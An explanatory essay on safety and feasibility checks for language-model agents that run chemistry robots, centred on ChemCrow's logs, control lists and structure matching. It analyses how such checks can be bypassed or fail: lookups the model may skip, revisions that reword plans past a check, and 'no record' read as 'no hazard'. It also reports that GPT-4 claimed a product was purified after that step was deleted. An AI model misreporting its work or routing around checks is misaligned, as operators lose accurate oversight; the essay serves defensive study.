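# Feasibility Checks and Expert Tools as Safeguards for Language-Model Agents in Chemistry and Other Physical Work

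## Language agents in the laboratory and the checks placed before they act

A language model is a program that continues text. A language agent is a larger program in which the model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose again. Some of these agents now plan chemical syntheses and operate laboratory machines. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, ChemCrow, which connected GPT-4 to 18 tools, including one that could send a synthesis to a robotic laboratory. In a later, larger project, Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company with an autonomous laboratory, worked with OpenAI to have ChatGPT design experiments for making a protein, and completed more than 30,000 of them in six months, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to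 run lab experiments* (2026).

A language model can write a fluent plan that is dangerous or impossible to carry out. Developers therefore often give the agent expert tools (specialist-made software or curated databases that supply answers the model would otherwise have to guess) and require some plans to pass a check before a machine carries them out. The practical question is how many bad plans such checks catch, and whether they catch more than a model does by rereading its own work.

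### The loop

ChemCrow follows a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). The model writes a "Thought", a sentence or two about where the task stands. It then writes an "Action", the name of a tool, and an "Action Input", what the tool should work on. Text generation then stops while the surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the text after the word "Observation". The model continues from there, and the cycle ends when it writes a final answer. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), which describes the same loop for industrial 3D printing, says the cycle also ends if the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

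Yao and colleagues put this formally. At step $t$ the agent has a context $c_t$, the record of all earlier observations and actions, and picks its next action from a set $A$. ReAct enlarges that set to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. A thought is an element of $L$ and changes only the context, so $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. Only an element of $A$ can affect the outside world. The model writes that action as text, such as a command to a heater, and a program then runs or rejects it. Other software can therefore intervene after the model names an action and before the program runs it.

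Tools change which mistakes occur. Yao and colleagues labelled 200 question-answering runs by hand, half from ReAct with a Wikipedia search tool and half from a model that reasoned in text alone. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the text-only failures and none of ReAct's. But 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, and 47% came from bad reasoning, including runs where the model kept repeating the same thought and action. The model in that experiment is long obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Agents can still repeat themselves, though. When Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, put an agent in charge of choosing measurements on a real chemical analyser, their software refused three repeated identical calls.

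### From a sentence to a command

Take a harmless request: dilute some blue food dye tenfold with water, warm it to 50 °C, and measure how much light it absorbs. Opentrons makes pipetting robots that take their instructions as Python programs. With the commands in Opentrons' *Python Protocol API* and Opentrons' *Heater-Shaker Module*, the agent's program for the first two steps might read:

```
pipette.pick_up_tip()
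pipette.aspirate(90, water)
pipette.dispense(90, plate["A1"])
pipette.drop_tip()
pipette.pick_up_tip()
pipette.aspirate(10, dye)
pipette.dispense(10, plate["A1"])
pipette.drop_tip()
hs_mod.set_and_wait_for_temperature(50)
```

The robot draws up 90 microlitres of water, puts it in well A1 of a plastic plate, changes its tip, adds 10 microlitres of dye, and waits for the heater to reach 50 °C before running any more commands. The plate then goes to an absorbance reader, another Opentrons module. Other manufacturers' devices use different commands. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* describes an attempt to put a single layer over all these commands, with simple "read" commands (get temperature) and "write" commands (set temperature) for any device that has a programming interface.

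The program must specify details that the sentence left out. A related command, `set_target_temperature(50)`, starts the heater and lets the program continue immediately, so a model that uses it and forgets the separate wait command will measure a cold sample. The nine lines above also omit `deactivate_heater()`. The robot does not switch the heater off when a program ends, so the plate stays hot until someone turns it off. People make similar mistakes. The text of the introductory example in Opentrons' own documentation gives the liquid's destination as well B1, but the code beside it sends the liquid to B2. Both wells exist, so a test of whether the command is valid would pass either one.

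### What a wrong command costs

An agent's error is more dangerous when a machine executes it than when a person reads it and can ignore it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists damaged equipment, wasted materials and safety hazards as possible results. In the dye example, dispensing 900 microlitres instead of 90 would overflow a 200-microlitre well and spoil the samples next to it. On the older Opentrons robot, the OT-2, a tall rack in the wrong slot can collide with the heater's latch. If ethanol is used instead of water, the same gentle warming produces flammable vapour. In work with more hazardous materials, *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) warns that one wrong command about the order of reagents or the temperature can cause spills, fires, explosions or injury. That survey ties the risk to how much authority the agent has and whether anyone can reverse its actions, which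 seems right because mixing two chemicals can't be undone.

Older laboratory safety rules rely on a trained person at the bench to notice problems such as a solvent smell or an overfull well. *Safe-SDL* (2026) makes this point about self-driving laboratories, and calls the difference between a model's skill with language and its understanding of physical constraints the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap."

Misuse is a separate risk that checks on volumes and temperatures don't address, because the machine may work perfectly while the request itself is the problem. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told Yellowstone Public Radio that AI could let people with little or no scientific training run experiments with questionable goals.

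### How software names a chemical

Software must identify the substance in a request before it can look up the hazard. Common names are unreliable for this because "blue food dye" covers more than one compound, and "alcohol" might be ethanol or the isopropanol in a first-aid kit.

A CAS number is a registry number for one specific substance. Ethanol's is 64-17-5. The last digit is calculated from the others, so a program can catch most typing errors, but it can't catch a correctly typed number for the wrong chemical. A SMILES string describes a molecule's structure as a line of text. Ethanol is `CCO`, which represents two carbons and an oxygen in a row, with the hydrogens implied. Software can use the string to calculate a molecular weight or find a reactive group, for example. One molecule can have several valid strings (`OCC` is also ethanol), so a program must convert strings to a standard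 form before comparing them.

To translate a chemical name into SMILES, ChemCrow queries a supplier's database first, then PubChem, a public chemical database, and finally OPSIN, a program that works out structures from systematic names. If the translation is wrong, a hazard database can return an accurate record for the wrong substance. Bran and colleagues concede that any tool becomes useless when the model gives it bad input.

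The record often includes a classification under the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), an international scheme for classifying and labelling chemical hazards. GHS sorts substances into classes such as explosives, flammable liquids and acute toxicity, and grades the hazard within most classes, with category 1 the most severe. For example, ethanol is a category 2 flammable liquid, while water has no GHS hazard class. The classification describes the contents of a single bottle. With a few exceptions, such as the class for substances that give off flammable gas in contact with water, a program cannot use it to determine what will form when the contents of two bottles are mixed. The classification also does not cover legal restrictions, which appear in control lists, the official lists of substances whose production or trade governments restrict.

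### Kinds of check

A **hazard check** tests whether a substance, mixture or action is dangerous or legally controlled. A **feasibility check** tests whether the laboratory can carry out the plan with the equipment, materials and conditions it has. The dye request shows that a plan can pass one check and fail the other. Dye in ethanol at 50 °C passes a feasibility check because the Opentrons heater covers 37 to 95 °C, but it should fail a hazard check. Dye in water at 30 °C is harmless but fails the feasibility check because the temperature is below the heater's range.

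The same software can check both equipment limits and chemical hazards. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a design that writes container volumes and maximum shaking speeds as machine-checkable limits, alongside a table of chemicals that must not come into contact. Many systems make only one of these two kinds of check. Liu and colleagues describe their checks as "operational rather than chemical." Their software controls which requests reach the instrument but does not test whether the experiment is hazardous.

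In an **external check**, the verdict comes from something other than a language model. For example, a program might add 90 and 10 microlitres and compare the total with the 200 microlitres the well can hold. In a **self-check**, a language model, either the same one or another copy, reviews the plan using only text. AutoLabs, an agent from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, uses a self-check. Its lead author explains in R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* that the finished protocol goes back to the model with a checklist, several times if necessary. For the dye, the checklist might include "do the volumes fit the wells?", and the model would answer from the text of the plan and what it learned in training.

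A **gate** is a point in the program that an action cannot pass unless a check has approved it. Without a gate, the agent can ignore the check. In Liu and colleagues' campaign, a gate blocked an injection because the researcher had not yet switched on agent execution, and the agent then posted its request in the shared project room for a human to read. The campaign also showed that a gate cannot stop a change that bypasses it. The researcher wanted to raise the approved limit from 20 injections to 30, but the interface had no way to do it, so the new limit went straight into the campaign record without formal approval.

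A **runtime monitor** is an external check that compares each proposed action with the current state during execution. A correct plan for the dye may become wrong within an hour because somebody has taken the plate away or left it half full. In Liu and colleagues' campaign, software on the instrument's computer rejected two requests because another session had control of the instrument and one because its queue of 20 runs was full, conflicts that a review of the written plan could not have found.

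### Four questions for each system

The label on a check says little about how much protection it gives. Four questions bring that out.

1. **What information does the check have that the model lacks?** It may be a legal list, the height of a rack or the reading of a sensor. If the answer is "none", the check can still catch slips, but it shares the model's blind spots. Anthropic reports that Genentech researchers had to steer its model Claude towards seeing that certain errors came from foam in protein samples and not from a software bug. A second copy of Claude with the same error messages might well have made the same mistake.

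2. **Does the model or the program decide that the check runs?** ChemCrow automatically compares a molecule with chemical-weapons lists when a user requests its synthesis. A check that runs only when the model names it as a tool can fail without ever giving a wrong answer, because the model may never call it.

3. **What happens when the check fails a plan?** The program may stop, print a warning and go on, or return an error so that the model can revise. Liu and colleagues' system does the last of these. That is sensible for a busy instrument and more worrying for a hazard, where a revision may remove the danger or merely the wording that triggered the refusal.

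4. **How did anyone measure its misses and false alarms?** A miss is an unsafe or unworkable action that the check lets through, and a false alarm is an acceptable action that it blocks. A count of refusals is not enough. Liu and colleagues' software refused or deferred 12 of 465 tool calls, which proves that the checks were switched on and doing something. It does not give the number of bad requests among the other 453, and many of those calls may never have been candidates for refusal at all.

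### Misses, false alarms and precision

Suppose a laboratory sends 1,000 plans through a check, and experts have established that 40 of them are unsafe.

| | Check blocks | Check passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Acceptable plans | 96 | 864 | 960 |

The miss rate, the share of unsafe plans that get through, is 4 out of 40, or 10%. The false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable plans that the check blocks, is 96 out of 960, also 10%. Precision, the share of blocked plans that were unsafe, is 36 out of 132, or about 27%. The check classifies 90% of both unsafe and acceptable plans correctly, but nearly three in four of its refusals are needless, and a chemist who sees that many will be tempted to switch it off.

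Precision depends on how common unsafe plans are. On a test set of 500 unsafe and 500 acceptable plans, the same check blocks 450 unsafe plans and 50 acceptable ones, for a precision of 90%. Unsafe plans are often far more common in test sets than in a working laboratory, so the check's precision may be lower in the laboratory. The miss rate covers only the faults that somebody thought to include in the test set. Some faults may also fall outside the check's *coverage*, which is the share of possible faults that it can represent. For example, a program that tracks only volumes cannot represent a cracked vial, and a test set with no cracked vials will not reveal that gap.

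This is harder to interpret when an agent may revise and resubmit its plan. If each new version of an unsafe plan had an independent 10% chance of passing the check, at least one of five attempts would pass about 41% of the time ($1 - 0.9^5$). Real attempts are not independent. A lookup on a fixed list returns the same verdict for the same CAS number every time, so repetition alone doesn't help the agent pass. A check that responds to phrasing could let an unsafe plan through much more than 41% of the time.

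## ChemCrow: hazard lookups before a synthesis

ChemCrow is a good first case because it puts hazard checks and a feasibility check between a typed request and a robot, and because its developers published logs of its runs. Researchers at EPFL and the University of Rochester released a preprint in 2023. Bran and colleagues published the journal version in May 2024, with an added affiliation to IBM Research, whose RoboRXN platform carried out the syntheses.

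Some of ChemCrow's 18 tools are general, such as web search, a Python interpreter and a tool for asking the user questions. Others look up or calculate facts about a molecule, including its price and CAS number. Three deal with safety. The rest classify, predict, plan or carry out reactions, mostly through IBM's online service, RXN for Chemistry. IBM's predictor and planner are themselves neural networks, so their answers are informed guesses, whereas a database lookup returns what someone entered.

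### From "insect repellent" to a running robot

ur-whitelab's *ChemCrow-runs*, the Rochester group's public collection of logs, includes a run that began with the request "Plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent." It went as follows:

1. GPT-4 searched the web for a common insect repellent and got back DEET, the active ingredient in many sprays.
2. It called Name2SMILES, which returned DEET's structure as a SMILES string.
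3. It called ReactionPlanner. IBM's service found 16 routes, and the tool selected one with a single reaction: combine 3-methylbenzoyl chloride and diethylamine, stir for 24 hours at 25 °C, concentrate, purify and store.
4. It called ExplosiveCheck on DEET and the two starting materials. The tool replied that the molecule was not known to be explosive.
5. It called ReactionExecute, which requested a procedure from IBM's service again and prepared it for the robot. The platform could not carry out "purify", so the software deleted that step.
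6. ReactionExecute asked the user to confirm. The user typed "yes", and the robot added the ingredients, stirred, concentrated and stored the product.

In its final answer GPT-4 wrote that the mixture had been "purified" anyway.

The plan also contains an arithmetic error. It lists a yield of 500 mg of DEET from 0.5 millimoles of 3-methylbenzoyl chloride, but that amount can give at most 96 mg, because each molecule of the chloride makes one of DEET and DEET weighs about 191 mg per millimole. The mistake may have come from the planner, or from the language model that turns the planner's machine-readable steps into prose. The log contains no warning about it. In the supplement to the journal version, Bran and colleagues give a different DEET procedure, with 3.2 millimoles of the chloride, one hour of stirring in a solvent and a wash with water, so it is unclear which amounts the robot used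 in the logged run.

The hazard lookups receive the names of substances but not the amounts, so they would not detect an error in quantity. Using too little starting material in a mild reaction only gives a disappointing result, but an equally large excess could be dangerous in a reaction that gives off a lot of heat.

### The three safety tools

**ControlledChemicalCheck** searches for a CAS number in the three schedules of chemical weapons and precursors kept by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons. It also searches the precursor list of the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls. The agent is supposed to run this check whenever it is asked to plan or execute a synthesis, and to stop at once if there is a match. The check has obvious limits because it requires an exact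 match on the number.

In one of ur-whitelab's logs, the user asked for a new, legal compound that acts on the body like the nerve agent sarin. GPT-4 first gave the lookup tool a SMILES string, but the tool required a valid CAS number. GPT-4 looked the number up, tried again, got a match and refused the request. In the same notebook, GPT-4 also refused this request without any tools. The run therefore shows that the lookup works on a well-known entry, but not that it stopped GPT-4 from helping with something it would otherwise have helped with.

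**ExplosiveCheck** queries PubChem for the substance's GHS classification and reports whether it includes "Explosive". A synthesis request also triggers this tool, and Bran and colleagues describe the response as "an appropriate warning or error". When a user asked for a plan to make nitroglycerin, the tool again rejected a SMILES string, accepted the CAS number on the second attempt and returned "Molecule is explosive". GPT-4 then decided how to respond and wrote a refusal.

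In the DEET run, GPT-4 gave the same tool DEET's SMILES string and the names of the two starting materials, separated by full stops. No single substance has that identifier. This time the tool returned "Molecule not known to be explosive" instead of a request for a CAS number, and GPT-4 repeated that result in its final answer as a statement about the reactants and the product. The lookup probably found no record and the software treated "no record" like "no hazard", though the log doesn't include PubChem's reply. No harm resulted, because DEET and its two starting materials are not explosives. The developers' warning about good tools and bad inputs applies here, since the tool apparently returns the same message for a failed lookup as for one that finds no explosive hazard.

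Even with perfect input, ExplosiveCheck only checks whether a substance is explosive. Diethylamine is highly flammable and corrosive, and the chloride is corrosive too. Their reaction gives off heat and forms hydrogen chloride, which the excess diethylamine takes up. The tool covers none of these hazards, and it cannot check a by-product that GPT-4 did not name.

**SafetySummary** has a wider scope. It retrieves PubChem's safety data for a molecule, and a language model summarizes the data under four headings: risks to the person handling it, GHS hazards, environmental risks and "societal impact", which includes whether the substance is controlled. Calling it on diethylamine should have brought up the flammability, but the DEET log contains no call to the tool. SafetySummary returns only advice, which can't itself stop a run.

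If PubChem lacks the information, GPT-4 may supply it, as long as the answer is explicitly labeled as coming from the model. The external check then becomes a self-check, and readers can tell the difference only from the label. This is most likely to happen with new molecules. In one project, ChemCrow searched for new chromophores (molecules that absorb light at particular wavelengths) and kept only candidates that appeared neither in patents nor in PubChem, so almost by definition PubChem could have no hazard record for them.

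### Tanimoto similarity

A lookup by CAS number recognises a listed substance but not its close relatives. To find relatives, software needs a number for how alike two molecules are, and ChemCrow's Similarity tool uses the Tanimoto similarity. It first reduces each molecule to a fingerprint, which is a record of the small structural features the molecule contains. In the fingerprint that ChemCrow uses, called ECFP2, a feature is roughly an atom together with the atoms directly bonded to it. If one molecule has $a$ features, the other has $b$, and they share $c$, then

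$$T = \frac{c}{a + b - c}$$

The denominator is the number of distinct features found in either molecule. It subtracts $c$ because $a + b$ counts the shared features twice. The result ranges from 0, for no shared features, to 1, for identical fingerprints.

If one molecule has 30 features, another has 40, and they share 20, their similarity is 20/(30 + 40 − 20) = 20/50, or 0.40. The score also depends on how many features each molecule has. A molecule with 10 features scores only 10/50, or 0.20, against a molecule with 50, even if the larger one has all 10.

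For example, Bran and colleagues compared their new chromophore with the molecules in the training data for their prediction model. The highest similarity score was 0.385, though a chemist comparing two versions of the same drug might consider that a poor match.

In ChemCrow, the measure helps the agent look for variants of a useful molecule and is meant to help it refuse variants of a dangerous one. PromptHub's *Chem Crow Agent System Message*, a copy of the public version's prompt, contains an instruction to stop if a molecule is a controlled chemical "or has high similarity with one". The prompt sets no threshold for "high", so unless a tool applies its own cutoff, GPT-4 has to decide whether a score of 0.40 counts as high.

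### Editing a procedure until the robot accepts it

ReactionExecute contains the feasibility check. The tool obtains a sequence of actions (add, stir, concentrate and so on) and submits it to the robot platform, which returns errors and warnings. A language model reads these and proposes a correction, and the tool submits the edited sequence. This repeats until the platform returns no errors or warnings. The tool then prompts the user for permission to launch.

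The DEET run needed one correction. ur-whitelab's log shows that the run for Takemoto's catalyst, a small organic molecule that speeds up certain reactions, needed more. The platform did not recognise one of the starting materials, and the software asked the user what to do. The user typed a general rule that if the robot lacks an ingredient, the model should add "(THF)" to its name and change the units to millilitres. The robot kept these ingredients as solutions in THF (tetrahydrofuran), a common solvent. The model applied the rule to that ingredient, proposing the same correction twice before the tool submitted it, and then to a second ingredient. The next correction was to increase the solvent to at least 15 ml, after which the platform accepted the sequence and the user approved it. The agent may have done the chemistry, but a user who knew how the robot's bottles were labelled got it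 past the first error.

The platform's acceptance shows that the robot has an ingredient under each name in the sequence, can perform each action, and has enough liquid for the reactor. GPT-4 could not have learned any of this by rereading its plan, because these facts are specific to one laboratory. The check is therefore fully external, and the synthesis cannot run until the plan passes it.

It establishes much less about safety, because the loop ends when the complaints end, and some ways of ending a complaint may not make the procedure safer.

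Removing the "purify" step left the DEET run with an impure product, which a chemist can purify later by hand. But if a procedure called for cooling to −70 °C on a machine that can only reach −20 °C, deleting the cooling step would remove the error and let the reaction run too hot. The logs contain no evidence that the loop distinguishes steps that purify the product from steps that keep the reaction under control.

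The user's rule replaced millimoles with millilitres. This worked because the supplement gives the solutions as 1 molar, so each millilitre contains one millimole and 0.3 millimoles became 0.3 ml. With a 2 molar solution, the same edit would have doubled the dose, and a check on names, actions and volumes would not have caught the error. People make mistakes with this conversion too. The supplement lists 0.3 ml of the 1 molar solution as 3 millimoles, ten times what it contains.

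ChemCrow's written plan for Takemoto's catalyst uses 0.2 ml of THF. The robot procedure uses 14.7 ml, more than 70 times as much, because of the size of the reactor rather than for safety. Extra solvent absorbs heat, which generally makes a reaction gentler. It also slows the reaction and puts more flammable liquid in the vessel, so whether it makes the procedure safer depends on the reaction.

The order of the checks also matters. In the DEET run, ExplosiveCheck came before the edits, and the log contains no hazard check after them. ReactionExecute didn't start from the plan that GPT-4 had checked. It received only the SMILES string for DEET and requested a new procedure. The robot's actions match the earlier plan apart from the missing purification, so the second procedure probably followed the same route. But 16 routes were available, and it could have followed another one with starting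 materials that nobody had looked up.

The last safeguard is the user's permission. In both robot logs, the user is asked only whether to launch a reaction that is ready, yes or no, and the final sequence of actions is not shown with the question. A user who has followed the corrections or has the platform's own interface open can give informed approval, but a "yes" from anyone else shows little more than that they still want the product.

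### Instructions and enforcement

ChemCrow's prompt and logs suggest that its control-list and explosives lookups are weaker than the check built into the program that Bran and colleagues seem to describe. They call the lookups automatic and write that a series of filters runs every time the agent receives a prompt.

The prompt that PromptHub reproduces asks GPT-4 to work through four questions before anything else:

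1. If the request is to plan or execute a synthesis, or to find or modify a molecule, check whether the molecule is a controlled chemical or very similar to one. If so, stop.
2. If the request involves any molecules at all, check whether any are controlled. If so, add a warning to the answer.
3. If the request is to plan a synthesis, check whether any reactant or product is explosive. If so, add a warning.
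4. If the request is to execute a synthesis, make the same check. If something is explosive, ask the user for permission to continue.

The list ends with "Do not skip these steps." A program that ran the checks itself would have no need of that sentence.

In the logs, GPT-4 chose to run the lookups after writing that it needed them. This is clearest in the sarin run, where GPT-4 looked up the structure, called the check with the wrong kind of identifier, found the right one and called the check again. If the program had screened the request on arrival, it would probably have stopped before these steps. The DEET log contains no control-list lookup, and the Takemoto log contains no hazard lookup of any kind.

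| Check | What makes it run | In the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Control lists | Instruction in the prompt | Ran for sarin; absent for DEET and Takemoto's catalyst |
| Explosive class | Instruction in the prompt | Ran for nitroglycerin and DEET; absent for Takemoto's catalyst |
| Valid identifier | The safety tool's own code | Rejected plain SMILES strings; let the mixed DEET string through |
| Robot can run the sequence | ReactionExecute and the platform | Ran for both syntheses |
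| User's permission | ReactionExecute | Ran for both syntheses |

A check that prints nothing could have run in the background. The Takemoto log uses different tool names from the others, so it may come from an earlier build, perhaps one that predates the safety instructions. Later versions may enforce more. But on this evidence, the program enforced the feasibility check and the request for permission, while the hazard lookups depended on GPT-4 running them and doing so properly.

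The model also decided what to do after a match. Under the third instruction, a request to plan the synthesis of an explosive should get a plan with a warning, but GPT-4 refused outright in the nitroglycerin run. Many people will prefer the refusal, but it shows that the model can depart from its written instructions, and it could also do so by being more lenient.

### What the developers demonstrated

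The robot made four compounds: DEET and three catalysts named after Schreiner, Ricci and Takemoto. Bran and colleagues identified each one by measuring the mass of the molecules in a sample. For DEET they calculated a value of 192 and found 192.14, which is good evidence that the intended molecule was present. They did not isolate pure products and give no yields for the four. A chemist appears to have made the fifth compound, the chromophore, at the bench, because its procedure uses round-bottomed flasks and column chromatography.

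Some of the safety in these runs came from equipment that ChemCrow did not design. Each reaction took place in a 100 ml stainless-steel reactor that the operators had emptied of air and flushed with nitrogen three times. This greatly reduces the risk of fire with a solvent like THF, whether or not the language model has looked up the hazard.

The wider evaluation covered 14 use cases, including planning syntheses, designing molecules and explaining reactions. Four chemists scored the answers for correct chemistry, sound reasoning and task completion, and preferred ChemCrow to plain GPT-4 overall. GPT-4, used as a grader, rated its own answers higher. None of these scores measures how often the safety tools miss a hazard or raise a false alarm. The published examples include three refusals, two involving nitroglycerin and one involving sarin. A check that missed half of all dangerous requests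 would still catch all three one time in eight ($0.5^3$). These were also about the easiest cases available, since both substances are well known and have clear database entries.

The ChemCrow paper also did not measure false alarms. For example, a pharmaceutical chemist could have a good reason to ask about the synthesis of nitroglycerin, which is a common heart medicine.

A smaller test shows that correct tool output does not always prevent mistakes. The task was to compare the products that two catalysts give from the same starting material, and the developers ran it five times. The tools returned the right structures every time, but in two runs GPT-4 misread one of the SMILES strings, inferred a double bond that the molecule doesn't have, and drew the wrong conclusion about the reaction.

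A tool's output can also lead the model to a wrong answer. One user asked for the boiling point of "the reaction product" of ethanol and isoamyl acetate, an ester. ReactionPredict returned isoamyl alcohol, and ChemCrow reported that compound's boiling point. GPT-4 without tools gave a better answer: the two don't normally react without a catalyst, and with one they form two products. The same error could make a hazard check incomplete. The third and fourth instructions in the prompt tell GPT-4 to check the products of a reaction, but if ReactionPredict returns only one of two products, GPT-4 may not look up the other.

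### The public release and later tools

The developers released a version with 12 tools and, according to Bran and colleagues, left out anything they considered hazardous, "in particular synthesis planning and reaction execution". This is a much stronger safeguard against misuse than an instruction in a prompt. Because the release is open source, anyone who runs it can delete the safety instructions, but they can't call tools that it doesn't include.

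The restriction seems to have loosened. The notes for an early release, on PyPI's *ChemCrow* page, give two reasons for the missing tools: limits on the use of outside services and "dual-use concern", the worry that the same tool could serve harmful ends. A later version of the notes, preserved on Ecosyste.ms' *Chemcrow* page, mentions only the limits on outside services. It also explains how to use IBM's service for "retrosynthetic planning", working backwards from a target molecule to its ingredients, and offers a package for running that tool on one's own computer. This looks like the synthesis planning that the developers had originally held back. The notes don't explain the change or mention robot execution.

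OSU NLP Group has since rebuilt the hazard lookup as *SafetyCheck* (2025), part of ChemMCP, a set of chemistry tools that different language agents can call. It retrieves PubChem's safety data, compares the molecule with a database of controlled chemicals and looks for close matches, jobs that ChemCrow split between separate tools. It also accepts a SMILES string, a systematic name or a common name, so the agent no longer has to find a CAS number first. GPT-4 had trouble with that step in both the sarin and nitroglycerin runs.

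*Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026), a review of AI in catalyst research, lists complex installation, fragile software dependencies and unreliable tool calls among ChemCrow's practical difficulties.

The agent still has to call SafetyCheck, so unreliable calls would affect it too. SafetyCheck also needs a language model to run, and it returns a written summary. For ethanol, the summary correctly includes the category 2 flammability rating and a statement that ethanol is not a chemical weapon. A person can read this easily, but code cannot use it to stop a run unless another language model reads it first. ChemCrow's older tool returned a fixed phrase when a CAS number was on a list, so a few lines of code could have watched for that phrase and stopped the run.

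## Control lists and hazard databases: what a lookup recognises

ChemCrow's safety tools drew on control lists, which governments negotiate, and on hazard classifications, most of which come from the companies that sell the chemicals. Customs officers, inspectors and suppliers rely on this information, but nobody compiled it to approve the steps of an experiment, and many lookup errors result from that.

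### How governments build the lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention has three schedules, and OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out the criteria for each. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with a history as weapons, or a high potential for such use, and little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for those that industry may make in large quantities. A chemical's schedule therefore depends partly on its commercial use as well as its danger. According to the annex, the schedules identify the chemicals to which the treaty's verification measures apply and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

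The Australia Group has a different purpose. National authorities use its lists to decide which exports need a licence. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) recounts that 15 governments founded the group in 1985, after a United Nations investigation traced materials for chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war to suppliers in several Western states. It now has 42 member states plus the European Union. Members agree on changes to the lists by consensus at meetings held once or twice a year, and sometimes adopt a change between meetings if nobody objects by a deadline. Critics call this too slow for new technologies, but Brockmann rates the group as the most consistent of the four export-control regimes at agreeing on changes to its lists.

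Members also apply "catch-all" controls, which let a government require a licence for an unlisted item if the buyer might use it for weapons. A lookup can't apply that rule, because it depends on the buyer and the purpose.

The Australia Group's *Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* (2025) had 91 entries on 1 October 2025. Members updated the group's control lists again at their June 2026 meeting (Australia Group, 2026). If an agent works from a stored copy, somebody has to keep it up to date, and a "no match" result doesn't show whether the copy is current.

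### Why registry numbers fall short

Each of the 91 entries describes one chemical and gives a CAS number, but a technical note on the list explains that members control every form of a chemical with the same structural formula, whatever its name or number. Some forms and mixtures have their own CAS numbers. Menthol is a harmless example. The natural form in peppermint oil is 2216-51-5, and the synthetic blend of that form and its mirror image is 89-78-1, so a program that compares only the numbers would not match them.

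The Convention's schedules raise a larger difficulty because some entries define whole families of chemicals. Such an entry gives a fixed core and a range of groups that may be attached to it, and every possible combination counts as listed unless the text exempts it.

Suppose a regulator wanted to list the simple esters that give many fruits their smell. An ester combines an acid with an alcohol. The regulator might write "any ester of a saturated, open-chain acid and a saturated, open-chain alcohol, each with one to ten carbon atoms". Counting the ways to branch the carbon chains gives 373 acids and 879 alcohols, so that one line covers

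$$373 \times 879 = 327{,}867$$

compounds, before counting mirror images. Chemists have probably never made most of them. CAS assigns numbers to substances that somebody has reported, so a table of CAS numbers could not cover the whole definition.

The OPCW publishes lists of known family members, which help but have the same gap. According to the *Handbook on Chemicals* page from NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, the 2024 handbook contains 2,236 chemicals that governments had declared by the end of 2023. The OPCW's online database contains 35,942. NACWC calls the database "more comprehensive" but does not claim that it is complete.

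### Matching structures

Stefano Costanzi, a chemist at American University in Washington, worked with the Stimson Center, a think tank, on software that checks the structure of a molecule instead of its name or number. They had customs officers in mind, who must compare export declarations with several lists, often without training in chemistry. The Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023) describes a prototype that works as follows:

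1. A user enters a name, a CAS number or a structure.
2. The software turns the entry into a two-dimensional structure and converts it to a standard form.
3. It compares the result with a database of individual chemicals and families from eight control lists.

In the ester example, the software would store the family as a pattern consisting of an ester group with a chain of permitted length on each side. Isoamyl acetate has the SMILES string `CC(=O)OCCC(C)C`. The software finds the ester group, counts two carbons on the acid side and five on the alcohol side, and reports a match. It doesn't need a record of isoamyl acetate to do this, so it would also match a member of the family that a chemist first makes next year.

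The prototype's weak point was the second step, converting names and registry numbers into structures. In tests in June, October and November 2022, it could match chemicals quickly "under the right circumstances", but it had no reliable way to do this conversion, and the testers first had to look up information in PubChem and other databases. ChemCrow's lookups depend on the same kind of conversion.

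Costanzi has since released a free web tool, Chemical Match Finder for Chemical Weapons Control Lists. American University describes it as new software with its own chemistry engine, which checks a substance against the Convention's schedules, the Australia Group's precursor list and a third international list. Users can upload a file of names or structures, and if they draw several structures together, the tool treats them as a mixture. Chemaxon, whose chemistry program ran Costanzi's prototype, sells companies similar software called *Compliance Checker*, which it advertises as covering the rules of 18 countries and six international conventions.

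These tools suit an agent well because software can test a structure against a fixed definition without using a language model. Their makers' descriptions don't include miss or false-alarm rates, so the case for them rests mainly on their design. A laboratory may also share some of the practical needs of customs work. The Stimson Center's *Software Tools for Strategic Chemical Trade Control Enforcement* (2024) summarises workshops with officials from 13 countries, where participants asked for tools that were cheap, fast and able to work offline.

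Bran and colleagues, who developed ChemCrow, took a different approach to unlisted relatives. They describe a broader version of ControlledChemicalCheck than the one in the logs. It accepts SMILES strings and warns if an unlisted molecule's Tanimoto similarity to any listed one exceeds 0.35. This supplies the cutoff that is missing from the prompt, but similarity is a poor substitute for a family definition. Methyl formate, with two carbons, and decyl decanoate, with twenty, both belong to the ester family above, yet they share few features and would get a low score. The cutoff is also loose enough that a similarity as weak as the new chromophore's 0.385 would trigger a warning.

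Biology has a counterpart in DNA-synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order compare requested sequences with those of dangerous organisms.

### Where PubChem's hazard data come from

Control lists leave out most ordinary laboratory dangers, such as fire and corrosion. For those, ChemCrow's tools used the GHS classifications in PubChem, a database hosted by the US National Library of Medicine. PubChem collects these classifications from other organisations and does not test chemicals itself. Evan Bolton of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information said that it "aggregates but doesn't curate", according to the laboratory-safety site ILPI (2015). Its records can therefore be incomplete, contradictory or wrong, and PubChem links to the original sources so users can judge for themselves.

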